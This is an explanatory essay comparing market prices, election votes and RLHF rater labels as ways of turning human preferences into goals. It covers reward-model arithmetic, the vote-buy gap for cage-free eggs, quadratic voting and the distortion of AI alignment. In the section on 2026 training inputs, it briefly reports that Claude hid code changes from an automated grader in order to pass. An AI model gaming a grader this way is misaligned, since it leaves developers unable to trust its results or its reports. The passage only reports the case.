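# Prices, votes and human rater labels compared as channels for human preferences

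## How prices, votes and rater labels turn wants into goals

Markets, elections and the training of AI models each contain a *channel*, a procedure that turns many people's choices into a signal that shapes the goal of a firm, a government or an AI model. In a market, people's spending gives firms a reason to make more of some goods and less of others. In an election, the count of votes decides who governs and on what program. In the training of an AI model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, people compare the model's outputs, and their comparisons influence what it will produce later. A purchase, a ballot or a rating can show a *preference*, which is a person's ranking of one option over another.

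### From a purchase to a firm's plans

Suppose a bakery sells a rye loaf for $6. A customer who buys one could have spent the $6 elsewhere, so the loaf was probably worth at least that much to her. Over a month, 3,000 sales bring in $18,000. Flour, wages, rent and power for the rye bread cost $15,000, which leaves a profit of $3,000. White bread brings in $12,000 that month and costs $13,000 to make. The baker has a reason to give more oven space to rye and, if the gap lasts, to rent a second oven. A rival who notices the queue also has a reason to bake more rye.

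Costs matter as much as sales. Flour has a price because other bakers and pasta makers also want it, so a profit means that buyers valued the rye bread at more than the ingredients and labor would have fetched elsewhere. Econlib's *Profits Are Social Authentication* argues that if a new toaster model is profitable, people's spending has favored making it over using the same resources for something else.

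The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises wrote in *Human Action* (1949) that a businessman who ignores what buyers want loses money, goes bankrupt and gives way to a competitor who serves them better. Only shops deal with consumers directly, but shops buy from manufacturers and manufacturers buy from farms, so a change in what people eat for breakfast can change what a farmer sows.

### From a ballot to a policy

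Election officials count ballots under a rule that the law sets in advance. Suppose three candidates in a district win 40, 35 and 25 percent of the vote. If the district's only seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, the candidate with 40 percent wins it. Under proportional representation, three parties with those same shares across a country would hold roughly 40, 35 and 25 seats in a chamber of 100. The same votes can therefore produce a single-party government or a coalition, depending on the rule. A rule that combines many people's preferences into one result, whether stated or implicit, is called an *aggregation rule*.

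In a parliamentary system, a party or coalition that wins enough seats to govern treats its win as a mandate to carry out its program. A ballot records a choice but not the reasons for it, so someone who likes a party's tax plan and dislikes its transport plan marks the same box as someone with the opposite views. The winners have to decide what they think the voters meant. Votes affect policy only after ministers draft bills, the legislature passes some of them, and agencies spend money and enforce rules. The next election gives the government a reason to care how voters see the results, much as next month's sales give a baker a reason to care what customers think of the bread.

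### From a comparison to an AI model's weights

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This makes it fluent, but it will continue a conversation unhelpfully as readily as helpfully. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for changing this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps, which developers often repeat: collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and using the reward model to adjust the language model.

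The feedback comes from *raters*, people who judge AI outputs for training. A rater typically reads a request and two outputs and marks the better one, which is called a *pairwise comparison*. Lambert shows why developers want such judgments in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two passable poems. Which poem is better has no right answer, unlike who is president, so somebody has to choose. The request, the chosen output and the rejected one become one row in a dataset.

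A *reward model* then learns from these rows to give any output a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*, the assumption that the chance of preferring one output to another depends on the difference between their hidden scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two outputs and $e$ is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or a 73 percent chance that a rater picks A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73 percent, because the formula depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent.

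Training a reward model means inferring scores from raters' choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation. Each comparison adds an error to a total, and the error is smaller the further the winner's score is above the loser's. The error is 0.69 if the reward model scores both outputs equally, 0.31 if it scores the winner 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the loser 1 point higher. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total. When 73 of 100 raters pick A over B, the best fit for that pair scores A almost exactly 1 point higher.

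This arithmetic gives the same result for a hundred raters who all waver as for 73 who firmly support A and 27 who firmly oppose it. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When raters want different things, fitting the scores amounts to a rule for combining their preferences, even if the engineers think of it as statistics.

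In the last step, the AI model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm changes the AI model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater needs to see these answers. The reward model has to extrapolate from the answers raters saw to ones they did not see, and from a small group of raters to everyone who will use the system.

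Because that extrapolation can go wrong, developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the AI model's probabilities move away from those of the model they started with. An answer that the starting model would almost never have written needs a very high score to outweigh the penalty. This keeps the AI model fluent and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are still meaningful.

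The developer chooses how strong the penalty is. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A or B in the pair above, where the gap is 1. In the idealized solution that Halpern and colleagues give, one penalty strength leads the trained model to write A 73 percent of the time when choosing between the two, which matches the raters. If the developer cuts the penalty to a fifth of that strength, A's share rises above 99 percent. The choice of penalty therefore determines whether the 27 percent of raters who preferred B keep some influence or almost none, as the seat rule does for small parties.

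### Preference, interest and considered judgment

Prices, votes and rater labels all start from what people choose, which can differ from their *interests*, meaning what is good for them. For example, a man who buys a large coffee at six in the evening shows that he prefers it to whatever else he could have done with the money. If he then lies awake until two, a night's sleep may have been more in his interest.

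His *considered judgment* is what he would choose with relevant information, time and reflection. If he had known how long caffeine stays in the body, he might have ordered decaf. But if he had a long drive home, he might have decided that staying alert at the wheel was worth a bad night's sleep, and bought the coffee anyway. A person can also think hard, with all the facts, and still misjudge his own good, so considered judgment also differs from interest. The café's accounts record only the sale, so they don't show whether he would have chosen the coffee on reflection or whether it was good for him.

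Ballots and ratings have the same limit. Casper and colleagues note that a reward model learns from human approval and has no independent measure of what is desirable, so it can reward outputs that please a rater without serving anyone well.

### Where the comparison comes from

Economists were comparing markets with elections long before chatbots existed. The standard reference is Kenneth Arrow's 1950 paper, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. Arrow began by observing that a capitalist democracy has "essentially two methods" of making social choices: voting, mostly for political decisions, and the market, mostly for economic ones. He opened his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, in nearly the same words, which Gaertner (1997) quotes in *Discussion of Arrow's Paper*.

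Arrow grouped voting and markets together because both combine the tastes of many individuals. He contrasted them with dictatorship, in which one person or a small group decides, and convention, in which choices follow traditional rules such as a religious code. Dictatorship and convention can easily be consistent because neither has to reconcile conflicting wills. Arrow's impossibility theorem came from asking whether a method that draws on many wills can be consistent too.

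Arrow distinguished between markets and voting. He defined a person's *tastes* as a ranking of situations by what that person consumes, while *values* add general standards such as fairness. Somebody may enjoy a neighbor's well-kept lawn, but that pleasure plays no direct part in a free market. Arrow held that the market reflects only tastes, and that the ranking by values is more relevant to judging what is best for society.

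The image of spending as voting is older than Arrow's paper. In *Human Action*, Mises cited the 1913 edition of a textbook by the American economist Frank Fetter for the description of the market as a democracy in which every penny is a ballot. Mises thought the comparison should be reversed, because a democratic constitution tries to give citizens the control over government that consumers already have over production. He also argued that markets serve minorities better than elections do, since votes for the losing side do not directly affect policy, while publishers print poetry for small audiences as well as detective stories for large ones.

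Mises was partly right, but he overstated his point when he wrote that no vote on the market is cast in vain. A publisher needs enough readers to cover the cost of a print run, so someone who is alone in wanting a book won't get it. Votes for losing parties can also count under proportional representation, which gives those parties seats and sometimes a place in government. Mises conceded that the rich cast more votes in the market, but replied that in a pure market economy people become rich by serving consumers well, a defense that depends on how people actually got their money.

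The penny-as-ballot image also doesn't specify what the votes are supposed to achieve. Writers usually trace the related term "consumer sovereignty" to the economist William Hutt's 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. According to Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, Hutt paid only passing attention to whether consumers end up better off and was concerned with who should hold power in a free society. Showing that consumers, voters or raters ought to be in charge does not show that the results serve their interests.

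The use of rater labels draws on ideas from both older channels, prices and votes. Casper and colleagues trace RLHF to revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers what people want from what they choose, and date the current form of the method to 2017. Halpern and colleagues survey work that applies voting theory to the question of how training should combine labels from raters who disagree.

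### What human labels do in 2026

In 2023, Casper and colleagues called RLHF the primary strategy for adjusting language models before release. Three years later, human labels are one of several inputs, and AI companies name most of the others in their own documents.

Developers still use comparisons. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published in July for Claude Opus 5, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among both its text and its image data, but does not specify how much came from people and how much from AI models. Paid workers supply at least some such data. A page of notes titled *Anthropic*, on the company's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists work with data platforms on preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. For the earlier Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's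 *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company on its use of data-labeling services and paid contractors. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 likewise lists information from users, human trainers and researchers.

Users can contribute training data without being hired to do so. Anthropic may train on a conversation when the user presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or agrees to share data. It may also use data from employees who work with internal versions of its models.

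A company can also set a model's goals through a written specification. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) describes at length the values and behavior the company intends for its models. The company gives it a crucial role in training and calls it the final authority, which all other guidance should agree with. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says the later training of its September and October models aimed at the values in that document. A company that writes such a text and trains toward it is closer to what Arrow called dictatorship or convention than to voting or the market. Disagreement is still a problem, though, because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, people have to settle which principles to include and what to do when those principles conflict.

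AI systems and computer programs also do some of the judging. In *AI feedback*, an AI model replaces the rater and picks the better output, often guided by written principles. In an automatically checked task, a program tests the result, for example by running code the AI model wrote. Anthropic reports that Claude hid code changes from an automated grader used in some training exercises in order to pass. OpenAI attributes part of the improved alignment of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to its grading during reinforcement learning.

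It is hard to tell from these disclosures how much of a model's behavior comes from human labels. Anthropic gives one size range for all its training text, more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), and no separate figure for preference data. The amount of preference data would be a poor measure of its influence anyway, since one sentence in a specification can affect the grading of millions of outputs. The documents do support the limited claim that human labels partly shape AI models' goals, alongside instructions and tests that a company chose. Prices and votes are partial influences too, since firms also answer to regulators and lenders, and governments to courts and lobbyists.

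### Questions for a comparison

The three channels differ in ways that bear on how well they serve people:

- How much does one purchase, ballot or comparison record about how strongly a person feels?
- Whose preferences enter, and with what weight?
- What does the aggregation rule do when people want incompatible things?
- Who can corrupt the signal, whether by fraud, by strategy or by shaping the preferences themselves?
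- How near do the recorded choices come to considered judgment?
- Who has no purchase, ballot or rating to offer?
- How soon do the people in charge learn of a mistake and correct it?
- How closely does the resulting goal follow the signal?

The answers bear on a larger question: which channel best carries people's interests into the goals it shapes, and under what conditions.

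## Why people vote for bans on things they buy

In November 2018, about 61 percent of California voters approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. At the time, about 14 percent of the eggs Californians ate were cage-free. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, matched the votes in 18,837 precincts with sales at nearby stores, where a dozen cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more on average. In the average precinct, support for the ban was 47 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of egg sales. Economists call this difference the *vote-buy gap*.

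The size of the gap between votes and purchases depends on the data. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, puts the yes vote at 63 percent and the cage-free share at 25 percent. On either set of figures, many of the yes votes must have come from people who were buying the eggs they voted to ban. Vukina and colleagues describe a similar case in Michigan, where 64 percent of voters approved compulsory deposits on drink containers in 1976. At the time, returnable containers made up less than 15 percent of consumers' beer purchases and less than 25 percent of their soft drink purchases.

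Someone would conclude from the sales figures alone that most Californians cared little about cages, and the opposite from the election results alone.

### An experiment with cookies

Statewide totals can't show that the same individuals bought caged eggs and voted against them. Vegans, for instance, vote on egg laws but don't buy eggs. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* by observing how each person shopped and voted, using real food and money. Participants first chose among a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, and nothing. The researchers then put them into groups, and each group voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for its own members. If the ban passed, everyone in the group chose again from the remaining options.

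In the control condition, about 80 percent of the people who had picked the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it. Since most of them voted against their own choice, voters who never buy eggs can't be the main explanation for the gap between purchases and votes.

Perhaps shoppers don't know what they are buying. WATTAgNet's *Why don't consumers buy the eggs that they voted for?* reports that when Lusk asked the American public to explain the gap between votes and purchases, 29 percent of all respondents gave this answer, the most common one. The experiment gave the idea some support. But Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?* reports that even when participants had clear information about the eggs in each cookie, the vote for a ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of purchases. Vukina and colleagues also found some support in the experiment for a bandwagon effect,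 in which people vote for a ban to fit in as they learn what others are doing.

The researchers tested two more explanations by comparing groups of roughly five and fifty members. One is that people vote for a ban because it affects more animals than a single purchase does, which should make a ban more appealing in a larger group. The other is that people vote for what sounds right when their own vote is unlikely to decide the result, which is more often the case in a larger group. Both explanations predict a bigger gap in the groups of fifty, but the gap was bigger in the groups of five.

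That left the researchers with the possibility that people have more public-minded preferences when they vote and more selfish ones when they shop, which mostly restates the puzzle. A drawback of the bans was that, depending on the condition, 22 to 43 percent of those who had bought a cookie bought none once only the more expensive one remained.

### Paying alone and paying together

Vukina and colleagues argue that a person with one fixed set of preferences can buy caged eggs and vote to ban them. In their model everyone buys one dozen eggs, either caged at a price $p_1$ or cage-free at a higher price $p_2$. Let $u$ be what a dozen eggs is worth to a shopper, and $N$ the number of other people who buy caged eggs. Let $\lambda$ be the amount in dollars by which each caged dozen bothers her, whoever buys it. Her well-being is then:

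- $u - \lambda(N+1) - p_1$ if she buys caged eggs
- $u - \lambda N - p_2$ if she buys cage-free eggs
- $u - p_2$ if a ban removes caged eggs from the market

In the shop, her choice changes the number of caged dozens by one. She buys cage-free only if $\lambda$ is greater than the price difference, $p_2 - p_1$. A ban removes all $N+1$ caged dozens, so she supports it if

$$\lambda > \frac{p_2 - p_1}{N+1}$$

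Suppose cage-free eggs cost $1 more per dozen, and a shopper and 99 other people each buy a dozen caged eggs. She will switch to cage-free only if each caged dozen bothers her by more than $1, but she will support a ban if each bothers her by more than one cent, because the ban removes all 100. If each bothers her by five cents, switching would cost her an extra $1 and relieve her of five cents' worth of bother, so she buys caged. The ban would cost her the same $1 but relieve her of $5 worth, so she votes for it. Better treatment of hens is a *public good* in this model, meaning that everyone who cares about it benefits, whoever pays. The hens can't buy or vote, so they count only through people's concern for them.

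Californians eat about 12 billion eggs a year, or a billion dozen. If 86 percent come from caged hens and a voter would pay a nickel to prevent each dozen of those, ending the practice would be worth $43 million a year to her. That figure is implausible, so a voter's concern must level off long before the number of eggs reaches the total for a whole state.

The precinct data fit the model but are a weak test of it. The gap was wider where cage-free eggs carried a higher premium, as the model predicts, but a higher premium discourages purchases under almost any theory. The gap was narrower where more voters had registered with right-leaning parties, which the researchers used as a stand-in for people who don't mind cages, but other factors, such as a general dislike of regulation, could also explain this. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't show whether group size matters, because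 every precinct voted on the same statewide ban.

Woolley's estimates come closer to measuring the public good. Woolley estimates from store sales that the typical shopper valued the cage-free label at about 11 cents a dozen, against a premium of about $1.06. Woolley then used the votes, and how support varied with the ban's cost to local shoppers, to estimate that the median voter valued the ban at about $20 a year. About $17 of this was for the overall improvement in hens' lives, which no shopper could bring about alone. The estimate depends on a statistical correction, because local cost had no visible relation to the vote in the raw data. According to Woolley, this is because places with a taste for premium food have both more expensive cage-free eggs and more support for bans, which hides the effect of cost. The method also can't separate motives, so the $17 could include the pleasure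 of doing the right thing as well as concern for hens.

The group-size result remains a problem for this explanation. If participants had based their votes on the number of eggs affected, more of them should have supported a ban covering fifty people than one covering five. But even fifty cookies are a trivial quantity, and participants may have reacted to the rule itself without considering how many eggs it covered. The experiment is strong evidence against the model's arithmetic but weaker evidence against its basic idea that shoppers decide for themselves while voters decide for everyone.

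### From the shop to the voting booth

The American economist James Buchanan had drawn this distinction decades earlier, in an article called "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market". Buchanan (1954), in *Vote et marché*, the article's French translation, objects that the slogan "one dollar, one vote" draws attention to inequality of power and hides the other differences between the two kinds of choice. He listed six differences:

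- A shopper knows she will get what she chooses, while a voter can't know which option will win.
- A voter is aware of taking part in a decision for the whole group, while a shopper treats prices and other people's behavior as given.
- A shopper bears the responsibility for her choice alone. Voters share it, and any of them can abstain.
- A shopper can have a little more of one thing and a little less of another, but the options in a vote usually exclude each other.
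- A voter on the losing side has to accept a result she opposed, while a shopper never has to take home something she rejected.
- People usually enter the market with unequal power and the voting booth, at least ideally, with equal power.

The second difference bears most directly on eggs. Buchanan gave two reasons why people might rank options differently when they choose for a group. One is that they identify with more people, so their values count for more and their tastes for less, as Arrow used those terms. A man could vote for Prohibition while still visiting his bootlegger and see no inconsistency. The other applies even to entirely selfish people. A businessman who puts up a billboard because his competitors have them may vote to ban billboards, since the ban would bind his competitors too. Vukina and colleagues later put this logic into equations.

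A ban also binds the people who voted against it, so a person might buy cage-free eggs and still vote against a ban because she doesn't want to force her choice on others. In the model of Vukina and colleagues, everyone who buys cage-free eggs also supports the ban. But Lusk, in *A Vote-Buy Behavior Gap*, describes a study in which people's private choices showed a stronger preference than their support for a ban did.

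Buchanan argued that somebody who votes for a project that brings him no benefit may be acting on nobler values, or may have failed to weigh the costs. The theory of *expressive voting* develops the second possibility. Hamlin and Jennings (2011) explain in *Expressive Political Behaviour* that a vote can express a person's values or identity, and that she may find this worthwhile whatever its effect on the result.

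Suppose a ban would cost a household $25 a year, and the chance that one vote decides the outcome is one in a million. The expected cost of voting yes is then 0.0025 cents, while a shopper who picks the cage-free carton pays the whole premium. The expected benefit of voting yes shrinks in the same proportion, so a voter who cares only about results would still vote as Vukina and colleagues predict. But even slight satisfaction from voting for kindness would outweigh both. Brennan and Lomasky (1994) used this kind of reasoning in *Democracy and Decision* to conclude that rational voters in large democracies will not consistently vote for the outcomes they prefer. In a passage that the blogger DBx (2019) reproduces in *Quotation of the Day*, they expected the low cost of a vote to the voter to encourage extremes "both altruistic and malicious".

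Brennan and Lomasky compared voting to cheering at a match and to talk at a dinner party. Hamlin and Jennings doubt these analogies and argue that most choices mix expression with concern for results. The egg evidence suggests such a mixture. If Woolley's correction is right, voters were less likely to support the ban where it would cost them more, so they didn't ignore their grocery bills. But Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* summarizes a survey of egg buyers in three states with cage-free laws, in which about a third would not vote to lift the ban for any saving. The question was hypothetical, so they gave up no money by answering this way. Californians who would vote to lift the ban wanted an average saving of $1.34 on eggs that cost $4.58.

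### Paying to close a platform one uses

Voters' motives are hard to separate in the egg case because a ban mainly helps hens. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which the people affected were the users themselves, and they stated their preferences in dollars throughout. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money each would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students knew that the researchers might later make them a real offer at a random price and hold them to their answers, so they had a reason to answer truthfully.

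TikTok users wanted $55 on average to deactivate their accounts while everyone else stayed, and Instagram users wanted $47. When the researchers told them that other participants at their university would also be asked to deactivate, the averages fell to $39 and $37, because a platform is worth less with fewer people on it. But TikTok users would pay $24 on average, and Instagram users $6, to have the accounts of all participants on campus deactivated, including their own.

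Most TikTok users would have preferred that their campus go without the platform, even though users' answers to the first question valued it at $55 a month. In the last question, 60 percent of them put a negative value on it, as did 46 percent of Instagram users for Instagram. The researchers call this a *product market trap*, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist. Among users who wanted the platform gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. Only 5 percent of respondents would have preferred a world without Maps, an app with no social side included for comparison.

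The sample was young, and the question covered one month on one campus, so the dollar figures may not hold for other users. The Instagram result is also much weaker than the TikTok result. Still, the experiment counts against some explanations that remain possible for eggs. Students had money at stake in each question, so the reversal is unlikely to come from students expressing views they wouldn't back with money. The reversal also doesn't require students to have one set of preferences as consumers and another as citizens. A student who hates being left out has good reason to demand $55 to leave alone and to pay $24 for everyone to leave together.

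### What a rater decides

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether cage-free eggs are worth the extra money. Answer A gives the added cost over a year, and answer B describes how hens live in each system. A rater has to mark the better answer, so she judges how well each one responds to somebody else's question. She doesn't pay the premium, because she isn't buying eggs, and she isn't deciding what shops may sell.

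The rater's choice therefore reveals little about her own view of cages. She may have voted for Proposition 12 and pick A because it is clearer, or she may buy the cheapest eggs and pick B because it taught her something. She may also set her own opinion aside if her instructions are to judge what would help the person who asked, but may not if they are to pick the answer she likes better.

On Buchanan's list, a rater resembles a shopper because she makes each comparison alone, and a voter because the result affects other people. The reward model applies her judgment to answers that strangers will read. She may never encounter the consequences herself, whereas the shopper eats the eggs and the voter pays the new price.

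A person could buy caged eggs, vote to ban them and prefer answer A without contradicting herself. Which of these choices she would stand by on reflection is a separate question. If most raters prefer answer B, the chatbot trained on their labels will tell more shoppers about the lives of hens, even though nobody asked the raters whether shoppers should pay more or whether the state should ban cages.

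## How much each channel registers about strength of preference

Suppose a company must choose one setting for a chatbot with three users. Under option A, the chatbot describes every picture in words. Under option B, it omits the descriptions, which makes its answers shorter. One user is blind and gains 10 from A. The other two can see the pictures and gain 2 each from B. These numbers measure well-being on a scale that all three share, an assumption many economists reject because nobody can observe such a scale.

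Option B beats option A by two votes to one, but total welfare, the sum of everyone's gains, is 10 under A and only 4 under B. The vote count uses *ordinal* data, which show only which option each person prefers, while the sum uses *cardinal* data, which also show by how much.

A signal's *resolution* is how much it records about which option people prefer, by how much, and how often. Purchases, ballots and ratings all have limited resolution, and each omits different parts of this information.

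### What a price records

*Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up for an option. It depends on wealth as well as desire. If the three users are equally rich and would pay $1 for each unit of gain, the blind user would pay up to $10 for A and the other two up to $2 each for B. Total willingness to pay is therefore higher for A, by $10 to $4.

Shops usually post a price instead of collecting bids, and customers take it or leave it. If one customer would have paid $15 for the bakery's $6 rye loaf and another would have paid $6.10, the till records two identical $6 sales. Each sale is a yes-or-no answer, much like a ballot, but it is about an amount of money, so different people's answers share a common unit. The baker can learn more by changing the price. If 3,000 loaves sell in a month at $6 and 2,400 at $7, then about 600 of the loaves sold at $6 were worth between $6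 and $7 to their buyers.

Customers also decide how many loaves to buy. A household might value its first loaf of the month at $12, its fourth at $6.50 and its fifth at $5. If the price is between $5 and $6.50, it buys four. Economists call the value of one more unit *marginal* willingness to pay, and buyers tend to stop near where it equals the price. The price of bread therefore measures what slightly more or less bread is worth to people, but we can learn very little from it about what they would lose if there were none.

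For many purposes, marginal values are enough. Starting in the 1960s, the economist Leonid Hurwicz studied how much information people must exchange to allocate goods efficiently, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter gave the question a precise form in 1974 by counting the independent numbers in the messages. For a competitive market in which $n$ people trade $l$ goods, the count is

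$$n(l-1)$$

In a market with 1,000 people and 50 goods, specifying the prices and trades takes 49,000 numbers. There are 49 prices, because people can quote prices in units of the fiftieth good. Each person reports how much she buys or sells of 49 goods, and her budget determines the fiftieth amount. Purchases must equal sales, so the last person's trades follow from everyone else's, which leaves 999 × 49 quantities. By contrast, describing one person's preferences over every possible basket of the 50 goods could take infinitely many numbers.

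These economists showed that if each participant knows only her own tastes and resources, no procedure can always reach an efficient result using fewer numbers than a competitive market does. The result assumes a technical condition that rules out tricks such as encoding several numbers in the digits of one. In 1982 James Jordan showed that the competitive market is essentially the only procedure that achieves this minimum and also leaves nobody worse off than before trading.

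The results assume that no buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices, that each extra unit of a good is worth less to a person than the last, and that one person's consumption doesn't affect anyone else. Caged eggs violate the last condition if shoppers care about what other people buy. The count also covers only the numbers needed to confirm that prices and trades are in balance, and finding those prices may take many rounds of adjustment. Efficiency is a weaker goal than high total welfare, since an economy in which one person owns almost everything can be efficient.

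If the company could sell two versions of the chatbot and each covered its costs, the blind user could buy A and the others could buy B. Nobody would have to compare her gain with theirs. Strength of preference matters much more when everyone has to accept the same option.

### What a ballot records

A vote between two options carries at most one *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. A vote for one of five candidates carries at most 2.3 bits. A ranking of all five has 120 possible orders, so it carries at most 6.9 bits. An American with 20 two-way contests on her ballot can supply up to 20 bits, and may then wait two years to vote again.

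More information about people's preferences doesn't necessarily reveal anything about their strength. A ranked ballot shows that a voter puts A above B and B above C, but she may be nearly indifferent among them or dread everything except A. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) explain in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* that if preferences can be of any strength, no rule that picks a definite winner from rankings can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best achievable welfare. With many voters, the rule with the best guarantee ignores the ballots and picks a candidate at random. One voter might care more than all the others combined, and the ballots wouldn't show it. This is a reason not to judge voting rules only by their worst case, but it also shows how little a ranking reveals about strength of preference.

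Turnout adds some information about strength of preference. If voting took an hour and each of the three chatbot users valued that hour at 3, the two sighted users would stay home, because they have only 2 to gain. The blind user would vote, and A would win. But turnout also depends on how much free time people have and how far they live from a polling place.

### Buying votes at a rising price

*Quadratic voting* is designed to let people show how strong their preferences are. They buy votes, and the total cost rises with the square of the number bought. Suppose $n$ votes cost $n^2$ cents, and each of the three users thinks one more vote has a 1 in 50 chance of changing the result. A vote is then worth 20 cents to the blind user, a fiftieth of $10. Her tenth vote costs 19 cents and her eleventh would cost 21, so she buys ten. A vote is worth 4 cents to each of the others. They buy two each,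 because the second costs 3 cents and the third would cost 5. A wins by ten votes to four, the same ratio as the gains.

The rising price makes people stop at a number of votes proportional to how much they care. A flat price wouldn't have this effect. At 10 cents a vote, the sighted users would buy none and the blind user would buy as many as she could afford.

In a group of three, people would not all see the same chance of being decisive. In a 2018 paper, Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proved that this problem fades as the number of voters grows, and that the share of potential welfare that quadratic voting loses shrinks toward zero. Their theorem assumes that voters' gains are independent of one another, that everyone knows how those gains are distributed across the population, that nobody colludes, and that voters care only about the result and their money. People who vote to express themselves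 would break the last assumption, because the count would partly measure the pleasure they get from casting votes.

Most trials of quadratic voting have replaced money with an equal budget of credits, which removes the advantage of wealth. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used the method to rank about a hundred bills competing for funds. Each legislator had 100 tokens, enough for ten votes on one bill or five on each of four. A bill on equal pay came first. The exercise showed that busy politicians can use the system, but it did not show whether the system chose better bills.

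Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez (2019) asked samples of Californians about four measures proposed for the 2016 ballot and used the answers to simulate thousands of elections. Quadratic voting gave higher average welfare than majority rule, judged by how much the measures mattered to respondents. But it sometimes let a minority win even though the majority had more at stake.

When every legislator gets the same 100 tokens to spend on votes, the votes show how much a bill matters to a legislator compared with other bills. A legislator who cares intensely about every bill has no more tokens than a colleague who hardly cares about any, so their votes can't show which of them cares more about a given bill.

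### Why win rates cannot reveal total welfare

Now suppose the three users rate pairs of answers, one written under A and one under B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with gains measured in the same units as scores, a gap of 10 leads the blind user to pick A 99.995 percent of the time. A gap of 2 the other way leads each of the others to pick A 12 percent of the time. If all three rate equally often, A wins

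$$\frac{0.99995 + 0.119 + 0.119}{3} \approx 41\%$$

of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to these labels scores A about 0.35 lower than B, and training moves the chatbot toward B.

More ratings wouldn't distinguish the first group from a different group of three, each of whom would gain 0.35 from B, because both groups would pick A 41 percent of the time. Total welfare is 6 higher under A in the first group and about 1 higher under B in the second. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist whenever the curve linking strength of preference to choice isn't a straight line. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens at the top, so once someone picks A almost every time, a stronger preference can hardly raise the share of her choices that go to A.

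Less consistent raters would give a better result here. If preferences had a tenth as much influence on choices, the blind user would pick A 73 percent of the time and the sighted users 45 percent, so A would win 54 percent of comparisons. The sighted users' weak preferences would barely affect their choices, while the blind user's strong preference would still have a clear effect. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes the general point that when choices follow preferences perfectly, they no longer reveal how strong those preferences are.

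### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much welfare people can lose because this information is missing. Their measure, *distortion*, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility (well-being per person) to the average utility a rule delivers. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of what was possible. In the chatbot example, choosing B gives a total of 4 when 10 was available, a ratio of 2.5.

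Let $\beta$ measure how closely raters' choices follow their preferences, on a scale where the most anyone can gain counts as 1. In the chatbot example, $\beta$ is 10. When each rater supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. The table applies the formula and shows how A would do in the chatbot example.

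| $\beta$ | Comparisons won by A | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 51% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 41% | 5.00 |
| Choices always follow preferences | 33% | No limit |

In the proof, one very good answer is mixed in with many mediocre ones. For example, with 100 users and a $\beta$ of 10, nine users gain 10 from the special answer and nothing from the rest, while the other 91 gain 0.2 from any answer except the special one. The special answer would give the group a total of 90, and any other would give about 18. The nine almost always pick the special answer and the 91 lean slightly against it, so it wins about half its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly among themselves, so every win rate is about 50 percent and no method can find the special answer except by luck.

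Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that favors options with high average win rates. Its worst-case distortion is at least roughly $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and at most the square of the formula above. This upper bound is 25 when $\beta$ is 10.

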